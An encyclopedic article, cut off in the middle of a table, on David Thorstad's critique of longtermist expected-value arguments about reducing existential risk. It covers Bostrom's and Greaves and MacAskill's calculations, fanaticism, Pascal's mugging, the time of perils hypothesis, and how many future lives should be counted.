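# David Thorstad's critique of astronomical value and expected value fanaticism

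## The argument from vast future populations

David Thorstad's critique of astronomical value is a set of arguments about how much good people can do by making human extinction less likely. Many longtermists, philosophers who give great moral weight to the distant future, hold that such work does far more good than almost anything else a donor or government could fund. Thorstad thinks their calculations are wrong. According to his CV, he received his doctorate from Harvard in 2020, spent three years at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a centre of longtermist research, and has held a post at Vanderbilt University since August 2023.

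The argument he attacks is a multiplication. Take the number of people who will live if humanity survives, and multiply it by the change that some project makes to the probability of survival. Divide by what the project costs, and compare the result with what the same money does now:

expected lives saved per dollar = (future lives at stake × change in the probability of survival) ÷ cost

If the first factor is large enough, the second can be minute and the project will still beat any ordinary charity.

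Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, though Thorstad's own models treat it as extinction only. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving fifty people has an expected value of five lives, so someone who ranks acts by expected value prefers it to saving four people for certain. Calculating expected value also requires a view about what makes outcomes good. Defenders of the argument usually start from the total view, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. They can therefore speak of "saving" people who do not yet exist, because on this view a happy life that would otherwise never have begun counts for as much as the same life rescued from malaria.

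### Bostrom's two calculations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known early form in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He asked how many lives could be supported by starlight that now goes unused if an advanced civilisation had already settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He put the number of stars there at 10¹³ and assumed that computers built around them could run simulated human minds. On those assumptions, each century of delay means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or some 10²⁹ every second. Counting only biological humans, at ten billion per star, he estimated the loss at about 10¹⁴ lives a second.

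Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a civilisation that arrives ten million years late loses less than one per cent of what it could have had, while extinction loses all of it. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years, and nobody today could speed up or slow down space settlement by nearly that much. For someone who wants to maximise total expected welfare, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", as Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes Bostrom. This ranking depends on the future being very long, but not on how many people a star can support, because that number scales the losses from delay and extinction equally.

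In 2013, Bostrom compared safety with saving lives now, a comparison that depends heavily on the size of the future population. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, sets out the calculation. Suppose that humanity never leaves Earth, never creates digital minds, and continues at a population of one billion for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Multiplying 10¹⁶ by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, gives 10⁸. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by that amount is worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives, and he called the scenario conservative. Thorstad disputes both that the scenario is conservative and that the reduction is small, since even this change in the total risk over a billion years would require an enormous fall in the risk of each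 century.

### From "best" to "ought"

The most careful statement of the wider view is *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021), which also appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025), a collection of work by supporters and critics. Greaves and MacAskill call their main thesis axiological strong longtermism because it concerns which options are better and leaves open what anyone is obliged to do. It holds that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall has near-best effects on the far future and does far more good in the far future than in the near future. These decisions are how a society or an individual should spend money that could go to any cause, and how an individual should choose a career. The far future begins surprisingly long after the decision, and they suggest a hundred years.

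To support their thesis in "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill need the expected benefits of improving the far future to greatly exceed those of helping people now. Their near-term benchmark is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For the number of future lives, their main estimate is 10²⁴. Most of it comes from scenarios they consider improbable, because the largest scenario tends to dominate any average of this kind. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way, for example, adds 10³² expected lives by itself. Because readers may distrust a case built on such scenarios, they repeat the calculation with a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted one of 10¹⁴. The restricted estimate counts only ten billion lives a century on Earth for a million years.

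Greaves and MacAskill's best-documented example is asteroid detection. By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million and had tracked nearly all the near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the impact of one would carry a 1% chance of human extinction, and that advance warning would cut that chance by a twentieth. On these assumptions, the survey lowered the risk of extinction by roughly one in three billion, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per $100 spent. With 10¹⁸ future lives at stake, each $100 saved 500 lives in expectation, at 20 cents a life. Thorstad reports their figure as 14 cents and uses that as the benchmark in his own paper. On the restricted estimate, the cost rises to $2,000 a life, about half the cost of saving a life with bednets.

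They run the same calculation for three further projects. The figures below are expected lives saved per $100, to set against 0.025 for bednets.

| Project | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey, already completed | 0.05 | 500 | 500 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids, $1.2 billion | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics, $250 billion | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
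| Work on the safety of advanced AI, $1 billion | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The left-hand column shows how much the results depend on the number of future people. If there are 10¹⁴ of them, further asteroid work saves far fewer lives per dollar than bednets, and pandemic preparation saves slightly fewer. Only AI safety saves clearly more, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence guides that estimate. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, well under the 1–10% that experts tend to give, and they assume that $1 billion would remove 1% of that risk. AI safety would also do worse than bednets if the future held 10¹⁴ people, the risk were 0.001%, and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk. In that case, $100 would save a thousandth of a life. Greaves and MacAskill call this combination of assumptions unreasonable, but they concede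 that the matter is contentious and ask for more research on the numbers.

Many moral theories allow people to favour their own projects and families, or forbid certain acts whatever good would come of them, so a claim about what is best does not settle what one ought to do. Greaves and MacAskill move from one to the other with what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument. Its first premise is that one ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They support this premise with the example of war, when people commonly accept that ordinary entitlements to luxury, family life and even personal safety give way. They then argue that today's most important decisions meet all three conditions. In those decisions, therefore, one ought to choose a near-best option, which, given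 axiological strong longtermism, will also be near-best for the far future.

Andreas Mogensen's *Staking our future* rejects an earlier version of the principle, which held that high stakes generally make prohibitions and personal entitlements insignificant. The newer version is more guarded, but the inference still requires enormous stakes. Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism* that as the available long-term benefits shrink, any duty to promote them weakens and the step from "best" to "ought" becomes harder to justify.

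### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Some critics accept the numbers but object to how expected value theory uses them. Greaves and MacAskill give an example in which one option saves a thousand lives for certain, while the other has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸) and otherwise saves nobody. The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, a thousand times that of the safe option, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die without saving anyone else.

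Fanaticism is the view that for any sure good and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that a gamble offering it at that probability is better than the sure good. Expected value theory implies fanaticism if there is no limit to how good outcomes can be. If the sure good has value *v* and the probability is *p*, the gamble has the higher expected value whenever the prize is worth more than *v*/*p*.

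Most people find expected value fanaticism absurd, yet it is hard to deny. Greaves and MacAskill summarise the main difficulty, which Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas set out as a sequence of gambles. The sequence starts with a thousand lives saved for certain. Each trade then reduces the probability of success by one per cent of its current value and makes the prize ten times as large. The first trade gives a 99% chance of saving ten thousand lives, which seems an improvement. After about 2,750 trades, the chance of saving anyone is one in a trillion, but the prize is unimaginably large. If each gamble is better than the one before it, and if "better than" is transitive (when A is better than B and B better than C, A is better than C), then the last gamble is better than the thousand certain lives. With more trades, the same argument applies to probabilities arbitrarily close to zero.

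Someone who wants to avoid fanaticism must either give up transitivity or hold that at some step in the chain, no increase in the prize, however vast, makes up for a slight loss of probability. Without transitivity, a person can prefer each step to the one before it and still prefer the starting point to the final step. Beckstead and Thomas call the second view timidity. A cap on how good an outcome can be would lead to timidity, because a prize already close to the cap can hardly improve. They show that timid theories imply extreme aversion to risk in some cases. Such theories can also make the ranking of two options depend on events in remote places that neither option could affect.

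Hayden Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism outright, bases an argument on that last oddity. He considers someone who denies fanaticism and prefers a particular safe option to a particular long shot. She is also unsure how much good or bad there is elsewhere in the world, such as in the lives of people in ancient India. If her uncertainty about that background is spread widely enough, the long shot offers at least as good a chance as the safe option of reaching any given level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some levels. She can then hardly refuse it. But she also knows that if she learned the facts about ancient India, whatever they were, she would go back to the safe option. Her choice therefore depends on her ignorance of facts she cannot change. The argument is strong against people who accept the total view, because it requires the goodness of separate lives to add up. Someone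 who doubts that can resist it more easily.

Writers often conflate fanaticism with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway, promising to return the next day with far more than it holds. Pascal does not believe him. The mugger replies that even a tiny chance that he is honest would make the deal worthwhile if the reward were big enough. He raises his offer, eventually claiming magical powers and promising quadrillions of extra days of happy life, and Pascal hands over the wallet. If Pascal gives him a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of delivering a thousand quadrillion days, the expected gain is a thousand happy days.

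Pascal's mugging combines a question about how to rank gambles with a question about what to believe. Fanaticism concerns only the ranking, since it takes the probability as given and holds it fixed while the prize grows. But the mugger picks the size of the prize, and Pascal may reasonably trust him less as it increases. If the probability that the mugger pays falls faster than the promised prize rises, the expected value of handing over the wallet stays small, and a fanatic can refuse. Pascal also has a strategic reason to refuse, because anyone known to pay will soon meet more muggers. Neither reason settles whether fanaticism is right, because someone who doubts the mugger still has to say what she would do if the chance really were one in a quadrillion and stayed there as the prize grew.

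Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their case might fail, though they think a whole society can change the odds of survival by more than the tiny amounts that raise this worry.

### Disputing the inputs

Thorstad mostly does not challenge the argument's moral assumptions. In *Three mistakes* he assumes a broadly total view of welfare and a broadly consequentialist view of acts, on which their value lies in their results. He does this partly out of charity to his opponents and partly to keep his argument separate from other objections. Those objections include the claims that adding happy people to the world is morally neutral, that it is reasonable to be averse to risk, that tiny probabilities deserve less weight than expected value theory gives them, and that present duties such as reparations come first. He worries that most of these objections are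 hard to defend once the longtermists' figures are accepted. If fourteen cents saves a life, an objector needs a very strong reason to spend the money on anything else. If the benefit is several orders of magnitude smaller, the reason can be much weaker.

His *High risk, low reward* follows the same plan. It challenges the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. Thorstad argues within standard expected utility theory to meet his opponent "on her own turf", and he describes objections to that theory as complements to his argument that would further lower the value of risk reduction. Fanaticism is only a side issue in the paper. In a footnote, Thorstad responds to the possibility that someone might try to rescue the thesis by claiming a small chance that human survival has infinite value. He replies that this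 would strengthen the worry about giving tiny probabilities too much weight.

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad uses a cautious count of 10¹³ future lives to estimate that the Spaceguard Survey cost about $7 per expected future life saved. He notes that someone could resist this estimate by adopting a non-fanatical theory of value, but he accepts it for the sake of argument. He concedes that long-term benefits may well have outweighed all other considerations in the decision to fund the survey, but argues that few decisions resemble it.

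So the dispute is over the inputs to the expected value calculation. Thorstad accepts that the future could be vast and that its loss would be terrible. He denies that a small cut in this century's risk secures much of that future if later centuries are just as dangerous. On his account, longtermists' own high estimates of the danger weaken their case unless the time of perils hypothesis is true, meaning that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

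## Why high risk lowers the value of reducing risk

Reducing a large risk usually matters more than reducing a small one, so people who want more work on existential risk tend to stress how large it is. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by the same date. Thorstad uses the term "existential risk pessimism" for the view that risk this century is very high, and he uses a figure of 20%. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that pessimism at best leaves the value of reducing risk unchanged, and on most assumptions lowers it.

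### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts from a model of Ord's, which he calls the Simple Model. An earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), also credits Thomas Adamczewski. In the model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Nothing of value follows extinction. The present century is therefore worth *v*(1 − *r*) in expectation, the next is worth *v*(1 − *r*)², and so on:

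value of the future = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth only four times as much as one century of human life if the risk is 20% a century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risk alone. It raises the chance of surviving this century by *fr*. Survival secures the present century plus a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which together make *v*/*r*. The gain is the product of the two:

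fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk adds the same value whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, but survivors can expect only five centuries, counting this one. Halving a 2% risk adds only one percentage point, but survivors can expect fifty centuries. Either reduction adds half a century's worth of expected value.

Since *f* cannot exceed 1, even a project that removed all of this century's risk would gain no more than *v*. With ten billion people alive, cutting the risk by 10% would still be worth about a billion lives. But a project that removed a trillionth of the risk would gain only a trillionth of *v*, or a hundredth of one life. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

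### Changing the assumptions

Halving a risk of 20% may be much harder than halving a risk of 2%, so it might be fairer to compare cuts of the same number of percentage points. This comparison is even less favorable to the pessimist, because lowering the risk from *r* to *r* − *f* gains *fv*/*r*, which shrinks as *r* grows. A cut of 0.1 percentage points gains 0.5*v* if the risk was 0.2%, but only 0.005*v* if it was 20%.

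Later centuries may also be worth more than this one, because they may hold more people with longer and better lives. If value grows linearly, so that the *N*th century is worth *Nv*, a relative cut gains *fv*/*r*. If value grows quadratically, so that the *N*th century is worth *N*²*v*, the cut gains *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*². Thorstad also considers cubic growth, which might describe the growth of a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a steady speed. The table gives the gain from a 10% relative cut in this century's risk.

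| Growth in value | Risk of 20% a century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth makes the risk reduction more valuable at every level of risk, but it helps the pessimist least, because most of the gain comes in distant centuries that a pessimist does not expect humanity to reach. Even so, the pessimist's figure under cubic growth, 60.5*v*, is substantial. Thorstad doubts that cubic growth is realistic, because demographers expect the world's population to shrink and expansion into space would have to begin soon to matter.

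Exponential growth can outweigh the effect of high risk. By Thorstad's formula, the value of the future is infinite at a 20% risk per century if each century is worth at least 25% more than the last, which takes growth of only about 0.2% a year. Thorstad replies that such growth cannot continue indefinitely. If income per person grew at 2.1% a year, it would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries. Greater wealth also need not increase welfare proportionally.

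Some projects might lower risk for longer than a century. In the Simple Model, removing all risk for the next ten centuries would gain 10*v*. Cutting risk by a fraction *f* in every century would gain *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*. If the risk is 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut gains five-ninths of *v*, and a permanent 90% cut gains 45*v*. The gain grows without limit as *f* approaches 1, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that would permanently eliminate existential risk.

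### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks the pessimist's best hope is the time of perils hypothesis. The idea goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations that gain the power to destroy themselves and then either learn restraint or perish. To model it, suppose that the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to a much lower level, *q*. Let V_SAFE be the value of the future from the moment the danger ends, which by the earlier formula is *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*. Cutting this century's risk by the fraction *f* then gains:

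fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ f V_SAFE

The term before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is always less than *fv*. The total gain depends almost entirely on the second term, which Thorstad calls the crucial factor. It multiplies the added chance of surviving this century, *rf*, by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹, and by the value of the safe future beyond them. The next table again shows the gain from a 10% cut, with a risk of 20% in each dangerous century.

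| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad accepts that a gain of 160*v*, combined with some growth in value, may well be astronomical. He compares a short period of danger to a weekend when someone has a 20% chance of dying each day but will have a long and happy life if they survive. That person should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted a year, survival would be so unlikely that it would make more sense to enjoy the time left.

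When the danger is brief, reducing a large risk is worth more than reducing a small one, as people would ordinarily expect. With two dangerous centuries, a 10% cut in risk is worth about eight times as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 2%. Thorstad's result therefore depends on risk staying high for a long time.

Thorstad stresses in an online discussion of the hypothesis that the later risk must also stay low. If a 20% risk returned for one century in every ten, survivors could expect only about fifty more centuries, even if the other nine carried no risk.

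The model measures time in centuries, so it can't show the effects of shorter projects. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Arvo Muñoz Morán's report for the research group Rethink Priorities, replaces centuries with years and lets a project's effects last for any length of time. In one example, the risk is about 20% over the next hundred years and 0.01% a year after that, until the universe ends in 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the next five years would add about 29 years' worth of value.

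### Three routes to safety

Pessimists think risk is high because technology has given people new means of destruction. Future technology will be more powerful, so their reasoning seems to suggest that risk will rise. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect it to fall.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Ord describes civilisational virtues, such as patience and unity, that humanity as a whole could acquire even if individuals did not change much. Thorstad finds this too vague to justify expecting a large, rapid fall in risk. He points out that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting the world would make the group whose interests each of them considers at most twenty times larger. This limits how much more a united world would care about extinction, but such a world could also do more to prevent it, since a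 ban that every state obeys might remove a danger that no state could remove alone. Thorstad also expects voters to reject any government that is much more patient than they are.

Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, society divides its workers between producing consumer goods and producing safety. Consumption raises existential risk and safety output lowers it. As people grow richer, further consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so a well-run society moves workers into safety. Under certain conditions, this shift is fast enough that risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed one for pollution.

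Thorstad objects that the risks most pessimists fear, engineered pandemics and advanced AI, come from new technology rather than consumption. Technology also differs from consumption in the model because it contributes to both the consumer and the safety sectors. Some safety research is itself dangerous. Ord, for example, opposes work on deflecting asteroids because people could use the same methods to steer one towards Earth. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that society allocates resources optimally, but every country would rather let others pay for global safety, and pessimists themselves complain that governments neglect existential risk.

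Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, address part of this criticism by focusing on technology. They argue that once a dangerous technology exists, stopping development does not make society safe, and that further development can reduce risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making society richer and more willing to pay for safety. But the worry about bad policy remains. In the abstract of their 2024 version, they list extreme policy failure as one of the conditions under which faster development typically raises risk.

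Space settlement would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI able to take over Earth. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but people will not build them for many millennia.

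Matthew Rendall, who has written two replies to Thorstad, argues in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that only a few settlements need to survive. Some groups would leave Earth to escape its civilisation. They might cut off communication, which would keep out dangerous software and ideologies, and distance would make them hard to conquer. One reader responded that an AI that could kill everyone on Earth could probably also reach fragile colonies, since spacecraft can already get to Pluto in about ten years. Rendall thinks few attackers would have a motive to attack the settlements.

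Even if Rendall is right, humanity has to survive long enough to establish the settlements. If that took ten centuries at a risk of 20% a century, humanity would have an 11% chance of surviving until then. That could still be enough if humanity then stayed safe for a billion years on average, because a 10% cut in this century's risk would gain roughly 27,000*v*. The lowest later risk in Thorstad's table is 0.01% a century, which corresponds to about a million years.

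### Artificial intelligence and lasting stability

In a footnote, *High risk, low reward* sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage every other risk. Thorstad returned to this possibility in an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety. He said people now respond to his other objections by arguing that if AI does not kill everyone, it will quickly become capable enough to remove all the remaining risks. For this reply to work, he said, risk would have to fall by four or five orders of magnitude and stay that low for about a billion years. He argued that anyone who thinks AI could achieve this needs "a singularity story". The singularity hypothesis is that the intelligence of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude.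 Thorstad has written a paper against it, though he acknowledges that others have built models in its favour.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, made a broader case for lasting safety in a September 2022 comment quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Time of perils*. He thinks existential risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection and sterilisation would protect them from engineered diseases. Local production would help economies recover from disruption. AI systems that share human goals would block those that do not, and AI police could enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman expects the world to keep changing until it reaches a stable arrangement.

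Shulman's last point directly challenges the assumption of constant risk. In the Simple Model, extinction is the only permanent state. If lasting safety is also possible, the outcome depends on which comes first. Shulman's argument requires AI that can reliably enforce rules, and such AI could arrive gradually, so Thorstad seems to ask too much when he insists on a singularity. But at a 20% risk per century, each additional dangerous century reduces humanity's chance of surviving until it is safe by a fifth. Shulman also does not estimate how far each of his mechanisms would lower the risk. And a bad regime able to police the world for billions of years could itself be an existential catastrophe, which Thorstad's models leave out because they count only extinction.

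Thorstad said in the same interview that he thinks existential risk is much lower than pessimists believe. The 20% figure is his opponents' estimate. His optimism does not refute the astronomical value thesis, because in his models a given relative cut in risk is worth more when the constant risk is low, provided later centuries are worth more than this one. But he argues that optimism creates another problem for longtermists, because it is harder to find practical ways to improve a future that is likely to go well anyway.

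### Uncertainty about the long-run risk

One reader of the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* objected that a constant risk guarantees eventual extinction, and so limits from the start how much good any reduction can do. In another discussion, Thorstad suggested treating the constant rate as a rough average over all centuries, which works well if risk does not vary much. He added that anyone who expects risk to decline has to explain why, since the technology that drives risk is advancing rapidly.

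Rendall's second reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, concerns uncertainty about the rate itself. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which Rendall finds far too low. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the true rate is at most a tenth as high. At a tenth of the Stern Review's rate, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 37%. If the two rates are equally credible, the average chance of surviving that long is about 18%. Averaging the rates first, to get 0.055% a year, would give only 0.4%. Over long periods, nearly all of the average chance of survival comes from the possibility that the risk is low.

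This makes the future look longer, but it does not by itself make risk reduction more valuable. In the Simple Model, a relative cut gains *fv* whatever the rate, so averaging over different rates does not change the gain. Uncertainty matters much more if this century's risk is high and later risk is unknown. Rendall puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5–10%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that risk will fall to 0.01% from the next century onwards, and otherwise it will stay at 20%. A 10% cut in this century's risk then gains about 20*v*, two hundred times as much as in the Simple Model. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell similarly objects that it is not enough for Thorstad to call the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", as he did in 2022.

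When a reader asked why he had chosen 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, Rendall said it was his subjective judgement. Thorstad has complained about this way of arguing in general, calling assignments of probability "not arguments, but rather statements in need of argument".

Rendall gives one reason to expect risk to fall. Nuclear war remains possible as long as the weapons exist, but humanity may face the danger from superintelligent AI only once, or never if such AI is impossible. Projecting today's AI risk into every future century would then exaggerate the chance of extinction. But Ord puts the risk from human causes other than AI at more than 8% this century, and if that continued, humanity could expect only about eleven more centuries.

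### Safety and speed

Thorstad's model also affects Bostrom's ranking of safety over speed, although *High risk, low reward* does not apply it there and what follows is an inference. Bostrom's claim that cutting risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years assumes that survivors last for billions of years. If the risk is 20% in every century, the same cut makes up for only five or six years of delay, since each century of waiting brings another 20% chance that humanity will never settle space. Public policy might plausibly bring settlement forward by a few years, so safety would no longer automatically take priority over speed. But if the danger ends after two centuries and survivors then last a billion years on average, a one-point cut again makes up for more than ten million years of delay.

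## How many future lives should be counted

The formulas above measure benefits in *v*, the value of one century of human life. Comparing safety work with bednets also requires estimates of how many centuries humanity will last and how many people will live in each. In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad argues that longtermists greatly overestimate these numbers because they leave out later extinction risk and assume that as many people will live in a place as it could hold. He circulated the paper in 2023, and the journal *Ethics* later accepted it.

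The paper's title alludes to the philosopher Derek Parfit's "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", which concerned errors in ordinary moral thinking. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, Toby Ord objected that Thorstad finds no error in anyone's moral mathematics and only disputes empirical assumptions. The objection is fair, and it fits Thorstad's plan of accepting his opponents' ethics.

### A billion years of risk

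The period risk, *r*, is the risk in a single century. The cumulative risk over *N* centuries is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ. Bostrom claimed in 2013 that removing a millionth of a percentage point of risk is worth a hundred million lives, assuming a future of a billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance (a millionth of a percentage point) of lasting that long, *r* can be no higher than about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad's draft gives 1.6). That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 20% that pessimists accept for this century. Thorstad therefore calls Bostrom's reduction very large.

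Ord accepts the arithmetic but denies that the project itself must make later centuries safe. They might become safe for other reasons, and the project would then only have to help humanity reach them. He thinks such low risk is possible because nautiluses have survived for 500 million years.

On this reading, Bostrom means a cut of 10⁻⁸ in this century's risk alone. The gain is 10⁻⁸ times the number of future lives expected if humanity survives the century, assuming a billion lives per century. With a constant risk of 20% per century, survivors can expect five more centuries, so the gain is 50 lives. With a risk of 1.8 in a million, the gain is about 5.6 million lives. It comes within 10% of Bostrom's hundred million only if later risk stays below about two in a hundred million per century. The cut can therefore be as small as Bostrom suggests, but his figure depends on almost perfect safety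 afterwards.

Ord says that Bostrom needs only a small chance of such safety, perhaps one in a million. But a one-in-a-million chance of 10¹⁶ lives is worth 10¹⁰ lives in expectation, so cutting risk by 10⁻⁸ would gain only 100 lives, not the original hundred million. Gaining a hundred million would take a cut of one percentage point. Ord's own estimate of the chance is much higher, and at 10% Bostrom's cut would gain ten million lives.

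Keeping risk that low would take cooperation between generations. Suppose humanity aims for an average risk of one in a million per century, and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten. Thorstad calculates that 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. Each would bear the full burden of its own caution but only a tiny part of the harm from extinction, and earlier generations could do little to punish one that broke the agreement. The economic model in *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec, 2025) suggests another obstacle, which is that the incentive to invest in avoiding extinction weakens as the threat grows. Ord, who praised Thorstad's discussion of the cooperation problem, has proposed a constitution for humanity that would commit each generation to its share of a limited budget of existential risk.

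### The price of biosecurity

In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per life-year saved of a $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes. They assumed the programme would remove 1% of the risk, and that extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ life-years, based on a population of ten billion on Earth for a million years. Their highest estimate of the risk, based on a survey, was 2% a century. On that estimate, the programme would save 0.01 × 0.02 × 10¹⁶, or two trillion, life-years at 12.5 cents each.

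Thorstad objects that people who escape a biological catastrophe may still die out from something else. Let *b* be the biological risk per century and *r* the total risk from all causes. Ten billion people live 10¹² life-years in a century. If the programme cuts *b* by 1% in every century, it adds:

10¹² × 0.01b ÷ [r(r − 0.01b)] life-years

Thorstad doubts that anyone today can lower the risk of distant centuries. If the programme cuts *b* by 1% in this century only, it adds:

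10¹² × 0.01b ÷ r life-years

With a biological risk of 2% and a total risk of 20%, the lasting cut adds about five billion life-years at $50 each, and the cut in this century alone adds one billion at $250 each. A few entries in the draft's tables do not match its formulas, so the costs per life-year below are calculated from the formulas.

| Biological risk per century | Original estimate | 20% total risk, cut in every century | 20% total risk, cut this century only | 1% total risk, cut this century only |
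|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.125 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 | $25 to $50 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $62,500 to $3.1 million | $3,100 to $156,000 |

(In the top right cell, biological risk stops at 1%, because it cannot exceed the total.)

Many governments value a life-year at tens of thousands of dollars, so $250 would still be cheap by their standards. But the best global health charities save a life-year for about $100, a figure Thorstad takes from the charity evaluator GiveWell. Biosecurity is now more cost-effective than those charities only with the survey's estimates of biological risk, and even then only in some cases.

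Thorstad reads Millett and Snyder-Beattie as assuming a cut in risk in every century. Their arithmetic fits a cut in this century alone just as well, provided a million safe years follow. On that reading, the estimated cost rises from $0.125 to $250 only because survivors can expect five centuries instead of 10,000. Ord likewise sees little difference between the objections about cumulative risk and background risk, since both depend on how long humanity lasts.

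He also defends the figure of a million years, which is about the lifespan of a typical species. Even a 1-in-400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would bring the average to 1.25 million years. Ord called it more contentious to assume that risk stays high. Another reader asked him why, and suggested that this was the main point of disagreement.

Ord was more interested in an objection Thorstad had put in a footnote. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the biological risk and the length of the future separately, then multiplied them. But a more dangerous world also has a shorter future. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, biological risk is 2% a century and humanity can expect five centuries. In the other, the risk is 0.01% and humanity can expect 10,000 centuries. Multiplying the average risk by the average length gives an expected loss of about 50 centuries. Calculating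 the loss in each world and then averaging gives about half a century, so multiplying the averages overstates the loss roughly ninetyfold.

Thorstad argues that if researchers overlooked several important factors, they have probably overlooked others, so nobody should be very confident about the value of reducing existential risk. This is a reason to distrust the calculations, but by itself it does not show that their results are too high, since the missing factors could raise or lower the value.

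### Carrying capacity and birth rates

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill draws stick figures that each represent ten billion people. If ten billion people lived on Earth in every century for another 500 million years, it would take five million stick figures to represent them all. Greaves and MacAskill calculate the totals for their larger scenarios in the same way, multiplying the number of lives a region could support per century by the number of centuries people might live there. Thorstad recalculates the totals assuming a constant risk of extinction.

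| Scenario | Lives per century | Centuries | No extinction risk | 20% risk per century | 1% | 0.1% |
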